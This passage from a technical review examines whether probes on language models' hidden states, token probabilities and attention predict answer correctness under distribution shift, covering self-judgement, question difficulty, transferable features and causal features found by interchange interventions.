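The self-judgement direction transferred in all eight cases. The correctness direction had an AUROC below 0.5 in all eight, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Every wrong answer in the conflict groups is one the model judges correct, so an AUROC of 0.30 for correctness is the same result as 0.70 for self-judgement. The direction Lu fitted on correctness labels alone also followed the model's judgement every time.

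The results were similar on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Lu inserted each answer option as if the model had chosen it, and did not fit anything on the new data. Across 16 combinations of model, fitting data and test, the self-judgement direction scored between 0.544 and 0.823, and the correctness direction scored between 0.206 and 0.487.

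Even on held-out questions from the subject it was fitted on, the correctness direction ranked the conflicts the wrong way round in seven of eight cases. The exception was Llama on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.693. A probe can therefore depend on self-judgement even without a change of subject, and its AUROC on ordinary data will still be high as long as conflicts are rare.

The correctness direction retained some information about correctness. When Lu analysed all four groups and compared answers to the same question, right answers scored higher than wrong ones that had received the same judgement. But the judgement affected the score two to four times as much as correctness did. The yes-or-no label may also be too coarse to fully control for judgement. A model may endorse right answers more firmly than wrong ones, and a direction meant for correctness would then pick up the difference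 in firmness.

Self-judgement is more than output confidence. Lu adjusted the scores for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and for its length, and the gap between the two directions remained in all eight transfers. The average log-probability tended to be higher for right answers in the film conflicts (AUROC for correctness 0.55 to 0.69) and for wrong answers in the mathematics conflicts (0.23 to 0.49).

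Lu's data don't show how common such conflicts are. Conflicts made up 25 to 45% of the answers in the final samples, but those samples contain only questions that the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and only confident judgements. The experiment also tests differences between averages. A more flexible classifier, or one trained on data with many conflicts, might do better.

This stand-in would predict correctness less well after a shift that makes the model a worse judge of its own answers. Suppose a probe detects the model's judgement perfectly, and the model endorses 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The AUROC for correctness is then 0.85. If the model endorses 70% of its wrong answers on a new kind of question, the AUROC falls to 0.60, even though the probe still detects the judgement perfectly. Models do change in this way between datasets. Of Llama's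 416 conflicts on MMLU, 403 were wrong answers that it endorsed, whereas on TruthfulQA 357 of 517 were right answers that it rejected.

### Familiar associations

A language model can get a fact wrong because it has learned little about the subject or because it has learned something misleading. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name and Chicago often appear together in text. The same association would give the right answer to a question about where he began his political career. If the model recalls the city the same way both times, its hidden states may give little sign of which answer is wrong.

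Cheang and colleagues tested this with 12,293 factual prompts on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They sorted the errors by blocking the model's access to the subject's name while it produced the answer and measuring how much its output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they called the error associated, because the answer depended on what the model had learned about the subject. They called the rest unassociated. An invented birthplace for someone the model has no information about would usually be unassociated.

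They then fitted separate detectors for the two kinds of error, each with 1,000 right answers and 1,000 errors. The table gives AUROC.

| What the detector reads | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
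| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

A lack of training examples can't explain the low scores for associated errors, because these detectors were trained on a thousand of them. Output confidence did not help detect these errors. The best probe still scored clearly above chance, so the hidden states contain some information about correctness beyond recall, though much less than one would infer from the scores for unassociated errors.

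Training the model itself had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to decline prompts that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers. On new prompts, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. The latter rate was similar to the 29.5% for prompts it had answered correctly.

Cheang and colleagues' sorting rule is rough because some right answers must fall below the average change, so some errors in the unassociated group may depend on the subject as much as many right answers do. Given the rule, we would also expect associated errors to resemble right answers in how information flows from the subject's name. But they found the same resemblance when they altered the hidden states at the subject's name and at the last token, which the rule doesn't use.

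Recall would be a weaker sign of correctness if the questions moved from obscure subjects to popular ones. Cheang and colleagues measured popularity by visits to Wikipedia pages. They found that Llama's answers about the least popular subjects were 5% correct, 1% associated errors and 94% unassociated errors. For the most popular subjects, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%, so associated errors rose from about 1% of all errors to 29%. If a single probe had an AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on unassociated ones, this shift would lower its overall AUROC from 0.93 to 0.86. Questions chosen for their tempting wrong answers would lower it further. The drop would be easy to miss because the model answers more questions correctly when the subjects are popular.

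Recall and self-judgement may overlap. Lu lists familiarity among the cues that could lead a model to endorse an answer, and a strong association with the wrong city could well lead it to endorse that city. Neither study measured both recall and self-judgement, so it isn't clear how many of Lu's wrong but endorsed answers are associated errors.

### Question difficulty

A probe can also do well by recognising hard questions. Suppose a model gets 90% of the questions right in the easy half of a test and 10% right in the hard half. A probe that gives every easy question a score of 1 and every hard question a score of 0 has an AUROC of 0.90, without using any information about the model's answers.

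Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how to separate this effect from information about a particular attempt. Of the pairs of right and wrong outputs that AUROC compares, let λ be the fraction in which both outputs answer the same question. Then

AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions

A score that depends only on the question is the same for every attempt at that question, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. If the test contains only one attempt per question, λ is zero and the AUROC measures only how well the score ranks questions, so a high value might come entirely from differences in question difficulty.

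Bulut found that probes can score well by picking up a problem's difficulty instead of whether a solution is correct. On 192,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a measure of difficulty that ignored the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.873, within the range others had reported for probes. Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that predicts success from the first few tokens of the reasoning. After four tokens, its AUROC was 0.849 across all problems but 0.496, about chance, when comparing attempts at the same problem. A probe fitted specifically to detect differences between such attempts detected only a small one on average.

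If a predictor relies on difficulty, another model should be able to make the same prediction, since the same questions tend to be hard for different models. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from an exam question alone whether Llama3-70B would answer it correctly. Llama3-70B's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B's 78.2%. But this particular comparison is weak evidence, because Llama3-70B answers about 78% of the exam correctly, so always predicting "right" would do about as well as either model.

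Their results with AUROC are more convincing. They trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, showing it each question, the answer and whether the answer was right. This version predicted Qwen3-8B's own correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's record. On Phi-3-mini, a model missing from its training data, it reached 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers. Question difficulty could explain these results, but a predictor given the answer can also check it against what it has learned about the subject. Neither explanation requires access to the hidden states of the model that gave the answer.

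This predictor transferred better to new models than to new data. When Xiao and colleagues moved it from the exam to trivia questions, it still ranked answers about as well as a predictor trained on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.896. Its probabilities were less accurate, with a calibration error of 0.105 against 0.023 for the trivia-trained predictor. Recalibrating it with 5% of the trivia data reduced the error to 0.031.

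In two studies, probes predicted how hard a problem is for people better than how hard it is for a given model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used problems from a school mathematics competition with known results for both students and models. It fitted separate probes to predict difficulty for students and the models' success rates, using hidden states from before the answer. The rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.83 to 0.87 for student difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 for model success rates (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) had found the same pattern across 60 models. In one model, the probe for human difficulty became more accurate during reinforcement learning, while the probe for the model's own difficulty became less accurate.

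Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a linear probe predicted a model's success less well when the model reasoned more. They ran gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort. Between the lowest and highest levels, its accuracy on several sets of mathematics problems rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. On the competition problems, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions of success and difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. They fitted a new probe at each level, so these declines didn't come from applying an old probe to new data. At the highest level, a small neural network reached an AUROC of 0.76, so the hidden states still contained some information about success that the linear probe couldn't use.

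Difficulty would therefore stop predicting correctness as well when something changes which questions the model fails. An upgrade or a larger reasoning budget could make hard problems solvable, while a change in the background could make the model fail questions it used to get right. When Huang and colleagues added typos to PriceTag, the numbers were no harder to compare, but the model failed more often. A probe that had learned to recognise hard comparisons would give the altered prompts the same scores as the originals. Comparing several answers to the same question also removes difficulty as a clue, so it is a useful check for any probe that reads the answer.

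### Evidence that models have private signals

Question difficulty doesn't account for everything that probes detect. Orgad and colleagues' probes at the answer token could pick out better answers from 30 attempts at the same question. Lu's samples contain one right and one wrong answer to every question, so difficulty can't explain those results either. Self-judgement could explain both sets of results, because a model may rate one answer to a question as correct and another as wrong.

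Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a signal of this kind early in the reasoning of a model solving synthetic logic puzzles. The model has 2.6 billion parameters and passes each token through its layers four times. Kirin's probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only outputs that had not yet stated an answer. In a test with 73 pairs of right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. On a second set of puzzles, the signal was strongest when the wrong attempt was going to settle on an answer first, so the probe was partly detecting timing. Another language model, fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens, did about as well on that set, so much of the information was in the text itself. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the test comparing attempts at the same question was inconclusive.

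In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for privileged knowledge, which is information that outside observers can't find. For each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they fitted probes to predict whether that model would answer a question correctly. They compared a probe on the model's own hidden states at the end of the question with probes on the other models' hidden states at the same point.

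On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage. But two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a probe that detects whether Gemma will succeed also predicts Llama's success most of the time. To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

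On these questions, a model's own hidden states predicted its correctness better than the other models' hidden states did, for all three models and all three factual datasets. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew from about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, which fits the idea that the advantage comes from recalling facts. There was no advantage at any depth in mathematics. Whether a model solves a problem seems to depend more on the problem's structure, which other models can represent equally well.

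The models' own probes had only a small advantage. In a version of the test that added a 32-billion-parameter model as a further observer, the advantage for the three original models was 0.03 to 0.08 AUROC at the best layer. The reported figures imply that their own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.53 to 0.59 on these questions. The test also handicaps the other models' probes. If Llama is right exactly where Gemma is wrong, any sign of Gemma's success that a probe detects is a sign of Llama's failure. The gap is therefore good evidence that models have some private information about their errors on factual questions, but it overstates how much a user would gain from that information on an ordinary mix of questions.

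## Which non-causal features hold up better

Most correctness probes use a whole hidden state, but a probe can also use other signals from the model's run, such as its token probabilities or how it spreads its attention over the text. All of these are causal-agnostic features, but some lose far less accuracy than others when the inputs change. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 such features on five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Of their seven datasets, three used short answers, two used yes or no, and two used multiple choice.

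### What the features measure

The simplest features are the model's hidden states, taken from the last token at the last layer or averaged over all tokens and layers. Either way, the probe takes several thousand numbers as input.

Other features come from attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head gives every earlier token a weight. One feature records the weights on the two tokens just before the current one. Another, the lookback ratio, compares attention to the prompt with attention to the model's own output:

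lookback ratio = average attention to the prompt / (average attention to the prompt + average attention to the output so far)

There is one such ratio for each head, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 of them.

Compressed features reduce the run to a handful of numbers. Top-m probabilities are the ten highest token probabilities at each step, averaged over the output. Internal variance, despite its name, is a set of three numbers. The first, circular variance, measures how much the layers' hidden states differ in direction:

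circular variance = 1 − ‖average of u_l over all layers‖

Here u_l is layer l's hidden state, averaged over the output's tokens and scaled to length 1. If all layers point the same way, the circular variance is 0. If two layers point in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, so the circular variance is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. The second number, the covariance determinant, is low when the layers' hidden states are nearly copies of each other. The third is the average entropy of the token probabilities, which is low when almost all the probability is on one token and high when it is spread over many.

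### New datasets and new answer formats

Srey and colleagues took about 1,000 questions from each dataset and, for each feature, fitted a linear probe on 80% of them. They tested each probe on the remaining questions, on other datasets with the same answer format, and on datasets with a different format. The table gives AUROC.

| Feature | Numbers the probe reads | In distribution | New dataset, same format | New format |
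|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged | Thousands | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state, last token and layer | Thousands | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Lookback ratio | About 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Attention to the two preceding tokens | Thousands | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Top-m probabilities | 10 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Internal variance | 3 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Covariance determinant alone | 1 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
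| Entropy alone | 1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The in-distribution column averages results across all five models, while the other two columns cover only Qwen-3-8B. The difference between columns therefore only roughly measures how much predictive performance a feature loses, but features can be compared fairly within a column.

In distribution, hidden states and attention score 0.05 to 0.07 higher than internal variance. On a new dataset in the same format, the lookback ratio still leads by 0.06, but the other three lead by only 0.01 to 0.04. When the format changes, internal variance scores far higher than every other feature, and the lookback ratio drops from joint second to near chance. The ratio may drop because it depends on the prompt's layout. A multiple-choice prompt lists the options, and one of the yes-or-no datasets puts a passage before the question, so the same ratio could mean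 something different in each format.

Srey and colleagues say that internal variance and top-m probabilities both transfer well, but the figures support this much more for internal variance. Averaged hidden states beat top-m in all three columns, by 0.07 in distribution and still by 0.05 on new formats.

On Gemma-3-12B, hidden states and attention again lost much of their lead, and several compressed features held up better. But the ranking of individual features changed considerably, and no feature was best throughout, so internal variance may not be the best choice for other models.

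The last two rows show a problem with features that consist of a single number. A linear probe on one number can only learn whether high values indicate a right or wrong answer and where to put the cut-off. AUROC ignores the cut-off, so on a given test set it depends only on the direction the probe learned. For the covariance determinant and circular variance, Srey and colleagues found that probes fitted on different datasets sometimes ranked the same test outputs in nearly opposite orders. The rise from 0.53 to 0.72 therefore probably means that some probes learned the wrong direction from their own training data, and Srey and colleagues warn against reading it as a benefit of distribution shift.

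If theory supplies the direction, there is nothing to learn backwards. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, measure how widely each attention head spreads its weights p_i:

spread = 1 − Σ p_i²

An attention head that puts all its attention on one token has a spread of 0, and one that divides it equally among four tokens has a spread of 0.75. The argument for using spread to predict errors is that further training would still change widely spread attention, so an answer that relies on it is less likely to rest on something the model learned well and more likely to be wrong.

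The score is the spread averaged over all heads, with nothing fitted. Across five models and five datasets, its AUROC averaged 0.736, about the same as the 0.739 of a hidden-state probe applied to data it wasn't fitted on. Fitting a probe on the separate heads improved predictions in distribution but not under shift. The unfitted score wasn't the best everywhere; on Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the entropy of the token probabilities did better.

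### Why fewer weights can help

In Srey and colleagues' experiments, a probe on a hidden state had thousands of weights and about 800 training examples. With so many weights, very different probes can fit the training data equally well, and that data can't show which of them will work on other datasets. A probe on internal variance has only three weights and a constant, so it has little capacity to fit the peculiarities of one dataset. But its three input numbers also carry less information about correctness, which is why it is less accurate before the distribution shifts.

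A probe with few weights can still depend on a large number of fitted values through its input features. SATMD, one of the 19 features, gives the probe one number per layer, the distance between the output's hidden states and those of typical correct answers. Computing these distances requires estimating the average and covariance of the hidden states at every layer from the training data, and these estimates may be wrong for new inputs. SATMD's AUROC was 0.65 in distribution, 0.56 on new datasets in the same format and 0.46 on new formats.

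Srey and colleagues also replaced the linear probe with two small neural networks. On in-distribution data, the networks improved predictions from some weak features but did little for hidden states and attention. On new datasets, they generally did worse than the linear probe, which would make sense if extra flexibility mostly helps a probe fit its training data.

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes and reached a different conclusion from Srey and colleagues. The type of probe made little difference under shift, except that linear probes could be substantially less robust, depending on how they were trained. Stacey and colleagues used different datasets and 1,800 training examples per probe, about twice as many as Srey and colleagues, and either difference could have contributed to the disagreement. Small non-linear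 probes are still worth testing.

They also found that the choice of hidden state matters more under distribution shift than in distribution. They scored probes by the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the average quality of the outputs improves as a user discards those the probe rates most suspect. A random ordering scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. For a probe on the middle layer, the PRR was 0.58 in distribution and 0.25 when the training data came from a different task. For a probe on the last layer, it fell from 0.52 to −0.05. Averaging the hidden states over the answer's tokens also held up better than using the last token alone.

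Srey and colleagues took one of their two main hidden-state features from the last token at the last layer, so it combines two choices that tend to transfer badly. They didn't test the middle layer by itself. A better choice of hidden state might close part of the gap to internal variance.

### From short answers to long texts

Srey and colleagues then tried a larger shift. They asked three models to write about 500 people, cities, films and other subjects. One language model split the texts into single factual claims, and another judged whether each claim was true.

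They fitted some probes on about 7,000 short answers from the seven original datasets and others on 256 labelled claims from biographies. They compared these probes with scores that need no fitting, such as semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled outputs differ in meaning. The table gives the average AUROC on eight further sets of texts, none of which supplied labels for fitting the probes.

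| Predictor | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state, fitted on short answers | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Internal variance, fitted on short answers | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Top-m probabilities from every layer, fitted on short answers | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Last hidden state, fitted on biographies | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Internal variance, fitted on biographies | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
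| Entropy, not fitted | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The best compressed features, fitted only on short answers, were about as good as semantic entropy, which requires five extra outputs per prompt. But entropy computed from the token probabilities of a single output did just as well without any fitting, so using the 7,000 labelled answers brought no improvement on average. Entropy is also one of the three numbers in internal variance, so it may account for most of what that probe detected in the long texts.

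All the scores are modest, and they vary between subjects. For example, internal variance fitted on short answers had an AUROC of 0.78 on Qwen's claims about films but 0.59 on its claims about events. The labels for these eight sets are less certain than the labels for the biographies used in fitting, because the judging model had no reference texts to check the claims against.

Labels from the target did help predict errors on the target itself. For Qwen, the hidden-state probe's AUROC on biographies like those it was fitted on rose from 0.65 with 64 labelled claims to 0.78 with 256, compared with 0.67 for internal variance fitted on short answers. For Llama, internal variance fitted on short answers did better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.66 for the hidden-state probe with 256 labels.

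Predicting errors doesn't necessarily require access to the model that wrote the text. Srey and colleagues fed Qwen-3-8B's claims to a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and computed the features from that model's run. Internal variance fitted on short answers then had an average AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.68 using Qwen-3-8B's own features. This fits Ashuach and colleagues' finding that most of what a probe detects is also available to other models. Customers who see only a model's output could use this approach, although the results depended on which second model was used.

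### Adding probabilities to hidden states

A probe can take both hidden states and a few compressed features as input. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, tested this with "data-agnostic" features, whose definitions don't depend on the task. For short answers, they added four numbers to the 4,096 entries of a middle-layer hidden state: the average and maximum entropy of the answer's tokens, and the average and maximum negative log-probability. For multiple choice, they added the probabilities of the four options, sorted from highest to lowest, and their entropy.

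The probe was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The table gives AUROC for some of the transfers. SQuAD and RACE test reading comprehension, Winogrande and SWAG test common sense, and MMLU is the multiple-choice exam.

| Fitted on | Tested on | Llama 2, hidden state only | Llama 2, with added features | Mistral, hidden state only | Mistral, with added features |
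|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Trivia | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Trivia | SQuAD | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Trivia | Winogrande | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| RACE | MMLU | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| RACE | SWAG | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| SWAG | MMLU | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On short answers, the added features raised the AUROC in all 18 transfers tested. On multiple choice, they raised it in all nine transfers for Mistral but in only five of nine for Llama 2, and the other four all involved SWAG. These comparisons don't include the four or five added features without the hidden state, so it's unclear how much the hidden state still contributed.

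The probe uses the added features alongside the rest, so whether it improves depends on how much weight it gives them. It learns that weight from its own training data. When a probe for Llama 2 was moved from RACE to MMLU, adding the features corrected 251 of its predictions and made 199 correct ones wrong. Ha and Vo measured each feature's contribution to the predictions. On MMLU with Mistral, the five added features contributed more than any entry of the hidden state. On SWAG with Llama 2, where the probe transferred badly, none of them contributed the most. If the hidden state looks more useful on the original dataset, the probe will rely on it even when the probabilities would have transferred better, as happened with the shortcut in the two-feature example.

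Ha and Vo tried to correct this by keeping only the 300 hidden-state entries that correlated best with correctness. With fewer hidden-state entries, the added features contributed more. They expected these features to improve accuracy most with 300 entries, less with one full layer, and least with five layers. This order held in seven of nine transfers for Mistral on both formats and for Llama 2 on short answers, but in only three of nine for Llama 2 on multiple choice. Choosing entries by their correlation in the training data can also preserve a shortcut.

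### Training on several datasets

A more varied training set should make dataset-specific shortcuts less useful to a probe. Stacey and colleagues tested this with a fixed number of training examples, so any gain comes from variety rather than quantity. The table gives PRR on short-answer questions for middle-layer probes and for output confidence, which they computed from the probability of the generated text without fitting anything.

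| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training questions | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Several other datasets, including some with the same task | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| One other dataset with the same task | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Several datasets with a different task | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| One dataset with a different task | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| None (output confidence) | 0.57 | 0.64 |

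Mixing datasets helped whether the task was the same or different, but every probe trained on other data still did worse than output confidence. The drop in score also depends on how researchers judge the answers. These figures use an automatic measure of factual consistency. When a language model judged the answers instead, the Llama probe trained on several datasets with a different task scored 0.48, compared with 0.68 in distribution.

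Neither output confidence nor a middle-layer probe helped much on unfamiliar long texts. Output confidence has no trained weights that could fail to transfer, but it was useless on summaries and long medical answers, with a PRR of −0.01 for Llama and −0.10 for Gemma. The probe reached 0.32 for both models when trained on the same kind of text, but only −0.05 to 0.12 when its training data came from elsewhere.

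Srey and colleagues got much poorer results from a confidence score on short formats, with an in-distribution AUROC of only 0.57. Their score averages the highest probability at each step over the whole output. For multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, they told the model to begin with the word "Answer", so fixed wording unrelated to correctness probably diluted the score.

Stacey and colleagues also combined the two methods. Their score relies on the probe for inputs close to the training data and shifts towards output confidence as inputs get further away. For Llama on short answers, it reached 0.66 in distribution, slightly better than either method alone, and never fell below 0.57 under shift. It didn't work on long answers, where no confidence score was reliable. The score also ranks each output against the whole test set, so a user would have to adapt it to judge outputs one at a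 time.

Varied training data seems to help most when some of it resembles the new task. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes fitted on a mixture of trivia and GSM8K, a set of school math problems, often had the best or second-best Brier scores on other factual and mathematical questions. On two broader exams, the mixture had no consistent advantage over a single dataset. In Ha and Vo's results, which fit this pattern, adding Winogrande to SQuAD didn't help a Llama 2 probe predict errors on trivia (its AUROC went from 0.67 to 0.66).

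### Adapting with a few new labels

If a user can label some of the new outputs, old probes can still be useful as ingredients. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection*, start with a direction in the hidden states for each of several old datasets. They fit another direction on the new labels and combine the resulting scores:

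score = b + Σ_s w_s × (standardised score from direction s)

The weights w_s can't be negative and must add up to 1. If an old direction is misleading on the new data, the method can give it a weight of zero but can't reverse it.

The direction fitted on the new labels would get too much weight if the same examples were used both to fit it and to choose its weight. Li and colleagues therefore split the new questions into three parts and score each part with a direction fitted on the other two. They use these scores to choose the weights, then fit the final version of the new direction on all the labelled questions.

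The experiments covered six question-answering datasets and five models, with each dataset in turn treated as the new one. With 25 labelled questions from the new dataset, a probe fitted on those questions alone had an average AUROC of 0.74. Combining it with directions from the other five datasets raised this to 0.81. With 50 questions, the figures were 0.77 and 0.82. On trivia, the gain shrank from 0.04 with 25 questions to 0.02 with 100, and almost disappeared with all the available labels.

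The 25 questions required 375 labelled answers, because Li and colleagues wrote each question in three ways and sampled five answers to each version. They labelled the answers automatically by comparing them with reference answers, but a user with a new kind of question may have no reference answers and would then have to check the outputs by hand.

With few new labels, the method gave most of the weight to the old directions, and it shifted weight to the new direction as labels accumulated. It can combine the old directions reliably because it learns only a few weights for them, instead of thousands. The old datasets still have to contain something relevant to the new task. All six datasets here consisted of questions with factual answers, and a second experiment, on whether steps in mathematical reasoning were correct, tested transfer only between branches of mathematics such as algebra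 and geometry. Neither experiment tested a shift as large as the one from trivia to GSM8K.

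## A comparison of causal and non-causal features on five tasks

Using fewer numbers, mixing datasets and adding new labels can all limit the damage from a shift, but none of these methods involves finding out what the model does with a feature. Huang and colleagues (ICML 2025) began by locating, for each of five tasks, a part of the hidden state that changes the answer in a predicted way. They then built correctness predictors on these parts and compared them with output confidence and ordinary correctness probes under ten distribution shifts.

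### Finding a causal feature

The search starts with a guess about how the model solves a task. One of the five tasks is to pick out the name that appears only once in a text like this:

"Then, Anna and Mark were working at the office. Anna decided to give a book to"

The right answer is Mark. A hypothesis from earlier research is that the model first determines whether the answer is the first or second of the two names, then outputs the name in that position. Huang and colleagues call such a hypothesis a high-level causal model. Here its only intermediate variable is the position, which can be "first" or "second".

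Suppose that in another text Lucy and Paul are working and Paul gives something away, so the right answer is Lucy, the first name. If we copy the position from the run on Anna and Mark into the run on Lucy and Paul, the model should switch from "Lucy" to "Paul". If it does, the part we copied must have worked as a position and not as a name, because "Paul" isn't the right answer to either text and doesn't occur in the text we copied from.

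Researchers call this an interchange intervention. The run they alter is the base, and the run they copy from is the source. Campos and colleagues compare it to debugging. A programmer pauses a program at the same line on two inputs, copies a variable's value from one run into the other, and lets the altered run continue. If the output is what the copied value should produce, the variable controls the output.

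A programmer knows where the variable is. In a language model, the position could be spread over many entries of the hidden state, and each of those entries could also carry other information. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. Its hidden state has two entries:

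h₁ = 0.94 x₁ − 0.34 x₂

h₂ = 0.34 x₁ + 0.94 x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which is right for every input. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying the value of x₁ into the base run should change the answer from false to true. Copying the entry h₁ leaves the answer false, because the sum only rises to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. The hidden state's component along the direction (0.94, 0.34) is exactly x₁, and copying that component changes the answer to true, because the two entries become 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88.

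Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns such directions. It makes the swap with the formula

h_new = h_base + QᵀQ (h_source − h_base)

The rows of the matrix Q are mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span a subspace. The part of the hidden state inside this subspace comes from the source, and the rest stays as it was in the base run. In the tiny network, Q has a single row, (0.94, 0.34).

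DAS finds Q by gradient descent, without changing the model itself. Over N pairs of base and source, it minimises

loss(Q) = −(1/N) Σ log p(predicted answer, given h_new)

where the predicted answer is the one the high-level causal model gives for that swap. For each task, Huang and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs from inputs that the language model had answered correctly, since these are the inputs on which it presumably used the mechanism. DAS doesn't determine how many directions Q should have, as *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), the source of the PriceTag task, points out. Huang and colleagues tried powers of two, and they also searched over layers and token positions or took these from earlier work.

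Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures success as the share of interventions after which the model gives the predicted answer. In the tiny network, swapping along the learned directions gives an IIA of 100%.

A high IIA is evidence that a subspace carries the variable, but DAS searches a large space and can find a swap that works for another reason. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to networks with random weights, which did no better than chance on their task. DAS couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden state was far larger than the input. They also studied a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found a subspace with an IIA of 100% for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", but it held the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them.

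Keeping the swap linear limits what the search can find. A search free to use any transformation could match any network to any algorithm, as *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) recounts. Comparing the learned subspace with a random one also helps guard against spurious matches.

The loss is another reason for caution, because it rewards directions with an ever larger effect on the answer. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared DAS with copying the whole hidden state. In one model that completed film reviews, the single direction that DAS found just before the output moved the answer three times as far as the whole state did. This is possible because the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so the other parts may move the answer in the opposite direction. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the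 loss to target the effect of the whole state, but Huang and colleagues used the original loss. A swap can also work through a pathway that is normally inactive, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) proposes several checks for this problem.

These objections concern whether a feature should be called causal. They matter less when the feature is used to predict errors, because researchers can directly measure how well it predicts them.

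DAS can also fail to find anything usable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a version of DAS to search for the carry in arithmetic problems with four-digit numbers. The best swap worked on only 1.6% of new pairs in one version of a model and 12.5% in another, although each swap replaced about half of the hidden state.

### From a causal feature to a score

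Huang and colleagues turn a causal feature into a correctness score in two ways. One is counterfactual simulation, which uses the output under test as the source of many swaps. Suppose the model answered "Mark" to the text about Anna and Mark. We copy the position from this run into ten base runs on texts whose answers we have already checked. If the model solved the task in the usual way, the copied position is "second", and every base run should answer with its own second name. If nine of the ten do, the score is 0.9. If the model solved it some other way, the copied part may determine the answer in only some of the base runs, and the score might be 0.5.

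The reasoning is easier to see in terms of probability. Let V be the causal variable, B everything else in the hidden state and Y the output. In a model that solved the task exactly as the high-level causal model describes, Y would depend on V alone. In practice B also has some influence. Copying V into runs with different backgrounds and averaging the results estimates

P(Y | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)]

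where E_B is the average over backgrounds. A high value means that V determines the answer almost regardless of the background. Such an answer should be less vulnerable to a shift that changes only the background.

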